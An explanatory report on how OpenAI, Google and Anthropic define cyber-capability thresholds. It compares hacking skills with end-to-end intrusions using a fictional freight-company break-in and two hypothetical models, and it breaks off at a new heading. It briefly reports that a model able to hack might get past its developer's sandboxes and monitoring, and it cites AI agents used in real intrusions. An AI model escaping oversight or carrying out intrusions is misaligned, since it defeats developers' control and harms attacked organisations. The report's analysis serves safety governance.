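# Component hacking skills or end-to-end cyber operations: what should make an AI model count as a cyber hazard

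## What are the parts of a cyberattack, and what is a unit of hazard?

An AI safety framework is a document in which a company that builds advanced AI models commits to testing them for dangerous abilities and adding protections when it finds one. The leading companies test for hacking, so each needs a rule for deciding when a model's hacking ability has become dangerous. Their rules differ. Some companies look for separate skills, such as finding a flaw in a program or writing code to exploit it. Others look for a model that can pursue a short instruction through a whole attack by itself, up to stealing the files. Some count either as dangerous, and some specify only an amount of damage.

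The unit of hazard is the capability used to decide whether an AI model counts as a cyber hazard, such as a single hacking skill or an end-to-end operation. The choice of unit matters because a model can be strong on one and weak on another, so two companies using different units could reach opposite conclusions about the same model. Choosing between units requires some knowledge of how a cyberattack proceeds.

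### A break-in at a freight company

Harrow Freight is a fictional company with 400 staff, an office network, a dispatch system and a database of customers' shipments. An intruder wants to copy the database and demand money for it.

The attack starts with reconnaissance. The intruder reads Harrow's job adverts to learn what software the company runs, collects employees' names, and checks which of its machines can be reached from the internet. This takes patience and some judgement about which facts are useful. The useful one here is that a remote-login server is two months behind on its updates.

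That server provides initial access. Getting in takes exploit development, the skill of turning a flaw into an attack that works reliably. (Another intruder might have used social engineering to get a password from an employee.) The intruder's account can run only a few programs and read very little, so the next phase is privilege escalation. The intruder exploits another flaw, this time in the server's operating system, to gain an administrator's powers. This also takes exploit development, along with a good knowledge of how operating systems enforce permissions.

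The database is on another machine, so the intruder needs lateral movement, which means going from one computer to others on the network. At Harrow, a saved password opens a second computer and then a third. Testers class this skill as network operations, and it depends less on flaws than on understanding an unfamiliar network and deciding where to go next. A restart or a changed password could cut off this access, so the intruder also sets up persistence, a hidden way back in. That requires malware development and evasion, the skill of looking like ordinary traffic. Finally, the intruder picks out the valuable records, copies them out slowly and, when Harrow refuses to pay, locks the dispatch system as well, ending an eleven-day attack.

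The order of the phases varies, and many intruders set up a way to get back in before they move to other systems. Every phase also requires the intruder to keep a plan going, an ability that is not a phase itself. This includes remembering what a file revealed a week earlier and trying another route when one is blocked.

### The kill chain and ATT&CK

Security specialists have two standard ways of listing these phases. The older is the kill chain, which divides an intrusion into seven phases: reconnaissance, weaponization (packing an exploit and a remote-control program together for delivery), delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin, at the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, adapted it from military targeting doctrine in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*.

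They chose the word "chain" because one missing link stops the whole process. They were writing for defenders, and concluded that an intruder who has a brand-new exploit but reuses old tools and servers will still fail against a defender who recognises those. They wrote that the exploit is "but one change in a broader process". Applied to AI, the same reasoning supports both sides of the argument over units. A model that supplies one link has not supplied a whole attack, but it has completed the chain if that link was the only one a criminal group lacked.

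ATT&CK, the other list, is a catalogue of behaviour seen in real intrusions, kept by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation. It sorts behaviour into tactics, meaning what the intruder is trying to achieve at that moment, and techniques, meaning how. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October 2026 version has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for company networks, and it adds AI-enabled techniques and an entry on an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. The Harrow intrusion fits the two lists like this:

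| Step at Harrow Freight | Kill chain phase | ATT&CK tactics |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the company | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance |
| Preparing and using the way in | Weaponization, delivery, exploitation | Resource development, initial access, execution |
| Gaining administrator's powers | None of its own | Privilege escalation |
| Moving to the database | Actions on objectives | Credential access, discovery, lateral movement |
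| Keeping a hidden way back | Installation, command and control | Persistence, stealth, command and control |
| Copying data, locking dispatch | Actions on objectives | Collection, exfiltration, impact |

Six of the kill chain's seven phases cover getting in and staying connected, and the seventh covers most of what happens inside the network. ATT&CK divides that later activity much more finely. A model that could establish a foothold and do nothing afterwards would cover six of the kill chain's seven phases but only roughly six of ATT&CK's fifteen tactics, so a claim that a model "covers most of the attack" means little unless we know which list the speaker is using.

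Counting ATT&CK entries is a weak guide to danger. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) sorted the activity of 832 accounts that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with the risk score they gave it (r = 0.27). Lateral movement was a much better sign of risk. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, against 46.8 for the whole group. Anthropic devised the score itself and picked accounts on which it held enough detail, so these figures describe a sample of Claude's misusers, not attackers in general. Still, the highest-scoring actor stood out because it had an AI agent chain ordinary techniques together, which had no entry in the version of ATT&CK then current.

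### Vulnerabilities, exploits and chains of them

A vulnerability is a weakness that someone could use to break a system's security. The *vulnerability* entry in the glossary of NIST, the American standards agency, covers weaknesses in procedures and internal controls as well as in software, so Harrow's outdated server and its habit of leaving passwords where others can find them both count. An exploit is the code or series of actions that uses the weakness.

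A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maintainers don't know about and so cannot have patched. An N-day is a disclosed vulnerability that the maintainers have usually patched, but that remains open wherever people have not installed the update. Harrow's login server had an N-day. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) argues that N-days are in some ways more dangerous than zero-days, because an attacker can compare the software before and after the patch to find the flaw.

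"Zero-day" has more than one meaning. NIST's entry for *zero day attack* requires only that the flaw was previously unknown. Google's threat analysts count a flaw only if someone maliciously exploited it before a public patch. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) uses Google's definition and counted 90 in 2025. If an AI model finds a flaw in a laboratory and the model's developer reports it privately, Google would not count it, though it is a zero-day in the ordinary sense of a previously unknown flaw. Safety frameworks that mention zero-days use the ordinary sense, because they address what a model could find.

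Even a single skill such as exploit development has grades. A proof of concept shows that a flaw is real, typically by crashing the program, while an exploit gives the attacker control. Xiao and colleagues gave several Claude models 18 security patches for the part of the Firefox browser that runs web pages' code, and asked for both. Claude Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most capable model, produced crashes for 14 of the flaws and working exploits for 8, while Claude Opus 4.8 produced 11 crashes and 2 exploits. The two models had similar results on crashes but very different results on exploits, so a company that writes "exploit development" into its rule still has to decide how far an attempt must get to count.

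Current software also has layers of protection, and one flaw often gets an attacker through only one of them. An exploit chain uses several vulnerabilities in sequence to take over a single system. Charrier and colleagues describe chains from 2025 with three or more links. One passed through the Chrome browser, a graphics library and a graphics driver, all on one Android device.

### Two meanings of "end-to-end"

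Specialists call such a chain "end-to-end" when it runs from the first flaw to full control of the target program or machine. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase this way for ExploitBench, a test built on 41 patched flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. The test divides exploit-writing into 16 capabilities on five tiers, and the paper compares reaching the top tier to taking control of an entire browser tab. Mythos Preview reached that tier on 21 of the 41 flaws.

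At Harrow Freight, that would at most get the attacker in. The Windows half of the study by Xiao and colleagues covers even less of an attack. The models started with an ordinary user's account on the test machine, and a "full chain" took them from there to the highest level of control. Mythos Preview achieved this for 8 of 21 flaws. This is privilege escalation, a single phase of the intrusion. Xiao and colleagues note that attackers in a real campaign also have to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. They single out exploit development because a shortage of experts had made it the tightest bottleneck.

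Other writers use the same phrase for the whole operation. *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* (Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa, 2025) describes an end-to-end chain that runs from reconnaissance to action on objectives, with an organisation as the target. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also has the whole operation in mind when it cautions that even expert-level hacking puzzles test skills in isolation, whereas real attacks link dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours to weeks. It built a simulated corporate network with a 32-step attack path to measure the difference. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents a set of openly available practice networks for AI attackers, opens with the same criticism of testing skills in isolation.

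"Exploit chain" is a clearer term for an attack on one system, and "end-to-end operation" for an attack on an organisation. Definitions of dangerous capability often blur the two. If a company's rule said only that a model must "autonomously carry out an end-to-end attack", one evaluator could accept the Windows result under that wording, and another could just as correctly reject it because no organisation was attacked.

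### What a threshold does

A capability threshold is a rule that connects an ability to a consequence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, describes how it works. A company decides in advance which ability could enable severe harm, then tests each new model for it. A finding that the model has the ability is the trigger, and the company must then add safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its conversations for misuse or limiting who may use it. Some frameworks also provide for holding back a release or pausing development.

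Companies could base their cyber thresholds on computing power, capability or risk. The computing power used to train a model is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of danger. Risk is closest to what people care about but is very hard to estimate reliably. Capability falls between the two on both counts, and the Forum reports that it has become the most common basis for cyber thresholds.

There are several ways to test a model's cyber capabilities. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model must break into a small prepared system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. A cyber range is a simulated network in which the model must link many steps. Controlled trials compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Developers often run the first two with safeguards off to learn what the model could do for someone who had got past its refusals. The Forum considers a single test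 unlikely to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, so experts must judge from mixed results.

### Four units, two models

The evidence in that pile counts for more or less depending on the unit. There are four main candidates.

A **component skill** is one ability tested on its own, such as discovering zero-days. The best argument for treating it as the unit of hazard is that a single skill can be a bottleneck. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) argues that the main danger of advanced AI in cyberattacks is a collapse in the cost of stages that used to require scarce experts or months of work. If most criminals couldn't attack because they lacked the skill for one stage, a model that supplied it would let more of them attack, even if people still did everything else.

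An **end-to-end operation** is the whole attack on an organisation, carried out without human steering. The worry is scale because, as the Forum notes, an automated attacker needs no operator's time and could work on many targets at once. An **either-or threshold** is met by whichever of the two comes first. A threshold of **added harm** is based on how much more damage people could do with the model than they could already, regardless of the method.

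Magpie and Mule are two hypothetical models. Magpie is very good at finding flaws and writing exploits, including for zero-days in well-maintained software, but it loses track of its task after an hour and cannot carry a plan from one machine to the next. Mule is mediocre at every step. It finds no new flaws and writes clumsy code, but it keeps notes, retries and always stays on task, and given a week it can complete an attack on a network like Harrow's.

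| Unit | Magpie | Mule |
|---|---|---|
| Component skill (zero-day discovery and exploitation) | Dangerous | Not dangerous |
| End-to-end operation (against a company like Harrow) | Not dangerous | Dangerous |
| Either-or | Dangerous | Dangerous |
| Added harm | Depends on the users | Depends on the users |

Both are exaggerated, but real models also have uneven skills. When Rodriguez and colleagues tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model long since superseded, it solved 40% of the challenges in operational security (avoiding detection and attribution) but about 6% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities.

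The verdicts also depend on the details of each rule. If the component skill had been lateral movement, Magpie would have passed as harmless. If the end-to-end rule had required a hardened target, with current patches and strong defences, Mule would probably have failed to break in, and neither model would have met the rule. The either-or rule as written catches both models, and it triggers as soon as either half is met. However, it also requires safeguards for models that a single-unit rule would not have covered.

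Added harm is the hardest unit to apply. Suppose a company sets the threshold at $1 billion of extra damage a year. If Magpie reaches 20 skilled gangs and each carries out one additional breach costing $80 million, the total is $1.6 billion, which exceeds the threshold. If it reaches only five gangs, the total is $400 million, which does not. Mule suits beginners. If 2,000 of them each carry out one additional break-in costing $200,000, the total is also $400 million, but if each uses Mule to break into ten companies, it is $4 billion. To use this unit, a company has to estimate how many people would misuse its model and what they could have done without it. Capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges measure neither, and a controlled trial can help estimate only what the model adds for its participants.

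## Which unit did each safety framework choose?

OpenAI sets two danger levels for hacking, and a model can reach either level through component skills or end-to-end operations. OpenAI has described one of these levels in three different ways. Google bases its threshold on how much harm a model would add, without naming a particular skill or type of attack. In 2024 it had a separate level for automated attacks, which it has since dropped. Anthropic's main safety policy has no cyber threshold. In the definitions that exist, words such as "hardened", "novel" and "many" can matter as much as the unit.

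### OpenAI's four clauses

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It focuses on severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. Each kind of ability has two levels. A model at High would significantly increase an existing danger, while a model at Critical could create one with no ready precedent.

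Both cyber levels have one clause about vulnerabilities and one about whole attacks, with a capitalised "OR" between them.

| Clause | What the model must do | Target | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| High: operations | Automate end-to-end cyber operations | "Reasonably hardened targets" | End-to-end operation |
| High: vulnerabilities | Automate the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities | Any, if the flaws are "operationally relevant" | Component skill |
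| Critical: zero-days | Find zero-days and build working exploits for them, "of all severity levels", with no human intervention | "Many" hardened, critical, real-world systems | Component skill |
| Critical: strategies | Devise and execute novel end-to-end attack strategies, given only a high-level goal | "Hardened targets" | End-to-end operation |

The vulnerability and zero-day clauses each require two skills together. A model that finds flaws but can't exploit them meets neither.

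At High, the general condition is that the model must remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", and OpenAI introduces the two clauses with "including by". The clauses are therefore examples of how a model could remove a bottleneck, and OpenAI could count another route, such as a model that tricks employees into handing over passwords on a huge scale. Someone could also argue that a model which finds usable flaws falls short of High if attackers already have more flaws than they can exploit, because it removes no bottleneck. The Critical clauses have no such general condition.

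OpenAI gives reasons for each level rather than for each clause. Its reason for High is that attackers could automate the kinds of attack they already carry out and launch many more, which might upset the present balance between attack and defence. OpenAI is also concerned that a model that could hack and work alone for long periods might get past the sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments) and monitoring that OpenAI uses to control it. OpenAI could then lose its ability to track every other risk.

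OpenAI's first concern at the Critical level is that a single actor who could exploit all software might cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI itself. It adds that novel operations are generally the most serious threat because they are unpredictable and scarce. OpenAI uses "end-to-end" in the narrower sense when it gives "end-to-end exploits for all software" among its reasons, but in the strategies clause the term most naturally means a whole operation.

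Together, the reasons make High a threshold about volume and Critical one about novelty. A model that used only familiar techniques to break into thousands of well-defended companies would be at High and might never reach Critical. That makes sense if defenders can learn to recognise familiar techniques, as Hutchins and colleagues argued, but less sense if an automated attacker finishes before anyone looks at the alert. The word "novel" could also exclude the kind of attacker that Guru and colleagues scored as the riskiest, whose AI agent chained ordinary techniques together.

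Before releasing a High model, OpenAI requires strong security and safeguards against misuse. Before using one widely inside the company, it also requires safeguards against the model acting on its own against OpenAI's wishes. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI commits to halting further development until it has specified what safeguards and security controls would be adequate. A dispute over whether an attack strategy was novel could therefore decide whether OpenAI has to stop work on a model.

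### What would count as evidence

To meet the operations clause at High, a model would have to take a short instruction and steal data from a realistic company network without a person choosing its next step. "Automating" implies that it succeeds often enough to replace people, so one success in fifty attempts would be weak evidence. OpenAI does not define "reasonably hardened", but Harrow Freight, with its out-of-date login server and saved passwords, probably falls short. Mule, the hypothetical model that is mediocre at everything but never loses track of what it is doing, could therefore steal Harrow's data every week without meeting this clause. If Harrow installed its updates, deleted the saved passwords and started monitoring its network, and Mule still got in, the case for placing the same model at High would be much stronger.

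Magpie, the hypothetical model that can write exploits but not sustain an attack, easily meets the vulnerability clause. "Operationally relevant" seems intended to exclude flaws that no attacker could use, such as a crash in a program that nobody exposes to outsiders. The clause doesn't mention zero-days, so a model that automated attacks on N-days might qualify too. In tests by Xiao and colleagues, Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for Firefox after the testers gave it the patches. This is good evidence of exploitation, but it is unclear whether OpenAI would count working out a flaw from its patch as "discovery".

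Whether a model meets the zero-day clause depends largely on what "many" means, and OpenAI gives neither a number nor a percentage. Suppose Magpie tries to break 40 well-maintained systems and succeeds with 6. That is a lot compared with what a human specialist could manage in the same time, but it is only 15% of the systems. OpenAI probably uses "all severity levels" to mean that the exploits must extend to the most severe kind. Read literally, the phrase also requires exploits for minor flaws, although a model that produced only the most severe exploits would be more alarming. "Critical systems" could mean power stations, or it could include the browsers and operating systems that nearly everyone depends on.

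The strategies clause is the hardest of the four to test. The target must be hardened, the model must start with only a goal, and somebody must judge whether its strategy was new. A cyber range with a planned route, such as AISI's corporate network, is poorly suited to this. Completing the route takes persistence and skill, but the testers devised the strategy when they built the network. It would be better evidence if a model found an unplanned route through a network that experts agreed was well defended.

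OpenAI runs automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores chosen in advance as signs that a model may have crossed the capability threshold. It tests a version of the model that almost never refuses, gives it the best available scaffolding, and treats the result as a lower bound on what the model could do. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, then weighs all the evidence and either concludes whether the model has crossed the threshold or asks human experts to investigate further. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

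The framework also has a separate entry for Long-range Autonomy, which OpenAI defines as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a long sequence of actions sufficient for a High-level threat. Its example is a cyberattack, including any social engineering the attack needs. This looks very similar to the operations clause, but OpenAI makes it a research category, an area it studies without setting a threshold, because it considers the threat models too immature. The operations clause therefore sets a threshold that depends on an ability OpenAI treats as something it can't yet measure well. The vulnerability clause doesn't have this problem, which is a practical argument for having both clauses.

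### Three descriptions of High

OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (December 2025) defines High as the level at which a model can write remote exploits that work on zero-days in well-defended systems, or can "meaningfully assist" with intrusions into companies or industrial sites that are complex, stealthy and intended to cause real-world effects.

The post's threshold is stricter than the framework's in the half about vulnerabilities and looser in the other half. The framework requires only operationally relevant flaws, whereas the post requires zero-days, remote exploits, and well-defended systems. A model that automated attacks on outdated servers like Harrow's could meet the framework's wording but not the post's. A model that excelled at privilege escalation but needed an account on the machine first could do the same, because its exploits would not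 be remote.

The half about attacks is looser, most importantly because the post requires only meaningful help where the framework requires automation. If a skilled criminal crew used a model during an intrusion to interpret an unfamiliar network and suggest where to go next, the model would have assisted without automating anything end to end. The post is stricter about the operation itself, which must be complex and stealthy. But "assist" still covers models that need a human in charge, and the framework's operations clause was written to identify models that don't need one.

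To judge whether OpenAI has kept its commitment, an outsider needs to know whether the post's wording or the framework's counts, because the answer can differ for the same model. One could defend the post as a summary for a general audience and treat the framework as the rule. The general condition about bottlenecks also gives OpenAI some room for interpretation, since expert assistance might be a bottleneck too.

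OpenAI began preparing for High before it was sure that any model had reached it. Its models' success rate on capture-the-flag challenges had risen from 27% with GPT-5 in August 2025 to 76% with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November, so it started planning and testing as though every new model could be at High. A company that does this can add protections before it settles exactly what "assist" means, but it still has to settle that before saying a model is below High.

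The remaining description is in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document that serves as the company's published framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and as its public summary under the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. It sorts cyber ability into three tiers. Tier 2 repeats both of the High clauses and Tier 3 repeats both of the Critical ones, so the unit is the same. Tier 2 also requires that the model give "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". The original High threshold doesn't specify which users the model must help, so a model that helped only large, expert groups might reach High but not Tier 2.

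OpenAI gives examples for each tier, and those for Tier 2 make the definition's either-or structure less certain. They include scaling up existing attacks, showing "technical novelty" in finding and exploiting flaws, running goal-driven campaigns, *and* operating consistently enough to increase damage or avoid discovery. Magpie has the novelty but can't run a campaign. It would be at Tier 2 if an evaluator treated the examples as separate illustrations, but not if the evaluator expected a model to show all of them, even though the definition uses "or".

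The examples also make the December post look more generous. OpenAI places "material technical assistance to active cyber operations" in Tier 1, the lowest tier, when the operations use known methods. That phrase is hard to tell apart from "meaningfully assist", so the model's level has to depend on whether the operation uses known methods (Tier 1) or is a complex, stealthy intrusion (High). Real intrusions often fit both descriptions.

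The legal document also sets a much lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A $5 billion ransomware attack would meet this threshold but fall far below the hundreds of billions in the *Preparedness Framework*. Yet OpenAI uses nearly identical cyber clauses in both documents, even though the amounts of harm differ by a factor of a hundred or more. It is hard to see how the capability definitions could have been derived from either amount.

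OpenAI has said it will revise the *Preparedness Framework*, but the cyber clauses appear to have stayed the same through the first decision to classify a model as Critical. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. On 18 August 2026, after early signs that its Astra model might have reached that level, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company "will evolve" the framework and needed a broader approach than the current one. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* said that Astra met the Critical threshold, which it described as finding unknown flaws and developing exploits across many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. This description restates the 2025 zero-day clause in plainer language but omits the part about novel strategies.

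### How Google's autonomy level disappeared

The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from May 2024, had two cyber thresholds, which Google calls Critical Capability Levels. The cyber autonomy level was for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on organisations with a "limited security posture", or weak defences. The cyber enablement level was for models that could let an amateur carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

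Google set one threshold for automating attacks and another for helping amateurs carry out attacks that require expertise, and it gave a separate reason for each. People with little expertise could already attack weakly defended organisations, so a model that automated those attacks would add no new ability, but it would make them much cheaper and allow them at scale. Severe attacks on important targets required expertise and effort across the whole kill chain, and the danger was that a model could help an amateur past the difficult steps.

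In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) kept two levels but measured both by cost. A model now met the autonomy level if it could "drastically reduce the cost" of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations. Full automation became one example of how this might happen, so a model that needed occasional human help could also qualify. The enablement level became cyber uplift, meaning the extra ability a model gives its users. To meet it, a model had to help significantly with high-impact attacks and reduce overall cost or resources by a factor of ten or more. Google DeepMind also changed the attackers it had in mind, to fairly well-resourced groups that could attack critical businesses, governments and infrastructure more cheaply, and therefore perhaps more often.

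The factor of ten was the most precise number in any of these cyber definitions, and it had a consequence for the unit. Suppose a severe attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 goes on developing exploits. If Magpie supplied the exploits for nothing, the attack would still cost $400,000. The reduction is large, but the rule required the cost to fall to $100,000. In general, if one stage accounts for a share *f* of the cost and a model makes that stage *s* times cheaper, the new cost as a fraction of the old one is

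(1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*.

Even if *s* is enormous, this can fall to one tenth only if *f* is at least 0.9, so a single skill could meet the rule only if it made up at least nine tenths of the cost of an attack. Because of the word "overall", the uplift level tended to cover models that helped with most of the operation, although the definition named no unit. The calculation covers money and time, but it does not work if a group could not obtain a scarce skill at any price. The cost without the model then has no clear value, and the rule did not specify how to compare it.

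Version 3.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 22 September 2025, drops the autonomy level after sixteen months and keeps only one cyber level, cyber uplift. A model reaches that level if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to produce additional expected harm "at severe scale". The definition no longer includes the factor of ten. The document doesn't give a reason for either change.

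Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) keeps this definition. It raises the recommended security for such a model to what Google calls level 2+, which adds protection against theft by insiders and well-resourced criminal groups.

| Version | Level for automated attacks | Level for help to attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (May 2024) | Fully automate opportunistic attacks on weakly defended organisations | Enable an amateur to carry out sophisticated, severe attacks |
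| 2.0 (February 2025) | Drastically cut the cost of end-to-end attacks on weakly defended organisations | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more |
| 3.0 (September 2025) | None | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm at severe scale |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | None | Unchanged |

A plausible explanation for the change is that Google wanted to focus on harm, however a model contributes to it. A single harm-based level can cover a model that supplies one scarce skill, one that runs whole attacks and one that does something nobody has listed. Google had acknowledged in version 2.0 that it was unclear how far that version's levels would translate into real harm. Defining a level by harm avoids that problem, at least in principle.

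The change alters which models count. Mule met the autonomy level in 2024 because it could attack a company with weak defences, such as Harrow, unaided. Under the current definition, Mule counts only if its attacks are "high impact". If it enabled 10,000 extra break-ins a year, each costing $100,000, the additional harm would be $1 billion a year. If another model raised the yearly chance of a $50 billion attack on a power grid from 1% to 3%, the additional expected harm would also be $1 billion a year (2% of $50 billion). The grid attack is plainly high impact, but the break-ins may not be, however much they cost in total.

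Magpie, by contrast, can probably reach the remaining level more easily than under version 2.0, because it no longer has to cut the overall cost to a tenth. If capable groups lacked only exploits, and Magpie supplied them, the additional attacks could be enough to qualify. So Google did not simply make the remaining level harder to reach when it removed the other one.

"Severe" is now the most important word, and Google does not attach a death toll or a sum of money to it. "Additional" is clearer because Google compares the harm with a world that has no generative AI, so a new model doesn't look harmless just because other companies' models are widespread. OpenAI similarly tracks an area only if its dangers would be new compared with what people could do with tools from around 2021. Both companies do let rivals' models affect which safeguards they apply, reasoning that a release adds less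 risk if something equally capable and less protected is already available.

Google describes a Critical Capability Level as the minimal set of capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, but its cyber level doesn't name any capabilities. Google says it has developed specific scenarios for each kind of risk and designs its tests around them, so that work must include a unit. An evaluator inside Google may know that a certain kind of exploit, used by a certain kind of group, would count. The public definition doesn't include this information, so nobody outside Google could check a verdict using the definition alone.

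Test scores alone would not show that a model had reached this threshold, as with any threshold of added harm. Google would also need to estimate how many attackers would use the model, against whom and with what result.

If a model reaches the level, Google requires a safety case before releasing it outside the company. A safety case is a structured argument that the model's protections have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. Unlike OpenAI at Critical, Google doesn't require those release protections before developing the model further. Version 3.1 also introduced Tracked Capability Levels, a lower tier for harm that is significant but not severe. Google created these levels for weapons, such as biological ones, and for models that might undermine human control. It did not create one for cyber, although many cheap attacks on small companies might have fit this tier.

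### Anthropic's missing row

Anthropic uses the first part of its safety policy to set out the abilities that call for stronger protection. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 8 July 2026, has four of them:

- helping people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons
- substituting for the rare experts needed to make new ones
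- being trusted with so much access that the AI system could carry out sabotage with catastrophic consequences
- automating or dramatically accelerating the research of large, top-tier teams

None of the policy's thresholds is about hacking, and no amount of skill at finding zero-days or running intrusions would by itself cross one. Neither the policy's changelog nor Anthropic's (2026) public list of versions mentions adding or removing a cyber threshold. Both describe version 3.0, from February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite and refer readers elsewhere for the reasoning.

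The policy does not directly explain the absence. Anthropic says it wants the document to focus on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most, which it defines as harms such as threats to human existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. Most cyberattacks, including very expensive ones, are far less severe than that. But a high bar doesn't fully explain the absence, because OpenAI's definition of severe harm is also very demanding and OpenAI still chose cyber as one of its three areas. The two companies seem to disagree about whether hacking could plausibly lead to harm on that scale, or about whether a threshold is the right way to deal with it.

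Hacking ability could still matter indirectly. An AI system could more easily sabotage its developer if it could break into the computers that monitor it, so cyber skill is relevant evidence for the sabotage threshold. The threshold for automated research covers fields in which rapid progress could threaten international security. Anthropic gives weapons development as one example, but its tests for that threshold currently cover only AI research. Both thresholds use a unit larger than a cyberattack, and a model could be an outstanding hacker without meeting either.

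Anthropic also commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. These reports must discuss the dangers in the four threshold areas "at a minimum", so the company can include cyber but doesn't have to. If Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose risks it has already analysed publicly, it must publish a new analysis. The risks listed for that analysis are chemical and biological weapons, dangerous misalignment and automated research, so a leap in hacking ability alone would not oblige the company to analyse hacking.

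Other documents may cover some of what is missing here. Anthropic says that it deals with legal definitions, such as those in California's SB 53, in separate compliance frameworks, and that its Usage Policy covers risks that are not catastrophic. The company also monitors accounts for malicious hacking, as the bans in the study by Guru and colleagues show. But a company can do this without deciding how capable a model must be before it needs further safeguards.

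A cyber row in Anthropic's table would still have worked differently from OpenAI's Critical level. The table has one column for what Anthropic plans to do and another for what it believes the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations unilaterally, because a careful developer that stopped while others continued might leave the world less safe. A cyber row would therefore have listed the hacking abilities Anthropic considered dangerous and the protections it would put in place, without necessarily obliging it to pause.

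### The definitions by unit

None of the three companies now judges danger by component skills alone or by end-to-end operations alone. OpenAI counts either as a sign of danger. Google used to have one level for automated attacks and another for help given to attackers. In version 3.0 of its framework, it dropped the first and redefined the second by expected harm. The table applies each definition to Magpie and Mule.

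| Unit | Definition | Magpie | Mule | Words that decide the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either-or | OpenAI, High (2025) | Meets it | Fails unless its targets are better defended than Harrow | "Automating", "reasonably hardened", "operationally relevant" |
| Either-or | OpenAI, Critical (2025) | Meets it if it can break enough important systems | Fails | "Many", "hardened", "novel" |
| Either-or, with assistance enough | OpenAI, December 2025 description of High | Meets it if its exploits work remotely | Unclear | "Remote", "meaningfully assist", "stealthy" |
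| Either-or, with a named type of user | OpenAI, legal framework, Tier 2 | Meets it if small organisations benefit, unless every example must apply | Fails unless its targets are better defended than Harrow | "Small organizations", "reasonably hardened" |
| End-to-end operation, or added ability for attackers | Google, versions 1.0 and 2.0 (2024–2025) | Uncertain in 1.0; in 2.0, fails unless exploits are nearly the whole cost | Meets it | "Limited security posture", "amateur", "overall" |
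| Added harm | Google, versions 3.0 and 3.1 (2025–2026) | Depends on who uses it | Depends on whether many small attacks count | "High impact", "severe" |
| No cyber unit | Anthropic, version 3.4 (2026) | No threshold to meet | No threshold to meet | None |

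## Does skill at the separate steps add up to a whole attack?

AISI has tested models on both separate hacking tasks and cyber ranges. Its results show that scores on the separate tasks rank models fairly well but are a poor guide to how often a model will complete an attack, mostly because small failure rates build up over a long series of steps. If the scores were a good guide, it would hardly matter whether a company used component skills or end-to-end operations as its unit of hazard, because both would flag the same models and the company could rely on the shorter skill tests.

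### The arithmetic of linked steps

Suppose an attack has *n* steps and fails if any step fails. If a model succeeds at each step independently with probability *p*, it completes the attack with probability *p*ⁿ.

For two steps at *p* = 0.90, the chance of completing the attack is 81%. For 32 steps, it is 3%. Raising *p* to 0.95 increases the chance of completing all 32 steps to 19%, and raising it to 0.99 increases it to 72%. A rise from 90% to 99%, which would look like modest progress on a skills test, therefore makes the model about 21 times as likely to complete a 32-step attack.

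Retries matter just as much. If the model can attempt each step twice, it fails a step only when both attempts fail. At *p* = 0.90 that happens 1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so one retry without penalty raises the success rate per step from 0.90 to 0.99, and the chance of completing 32 steps from 3% to 72%. Persistence can make up for a lot of missing skill. Mule, the hypothetical model that is mediocre at everything but always stays on task, might succeed on only 60% of its attempts, but with five attempts at every step it would still complete 72% of 32-step attacks.

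This assumes that a second attempt is as likely to work as the first. That is reasonable if the model mistyped a command, but a model that doesn't know how to attack a certain kind of server will probably keep failing. Rodriguez and colleagues saw both kinds of failure in Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made simple syntax errors and also got stuck in loops, trying minor variations of an approach that wasn't working.

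### How defenders take retries away

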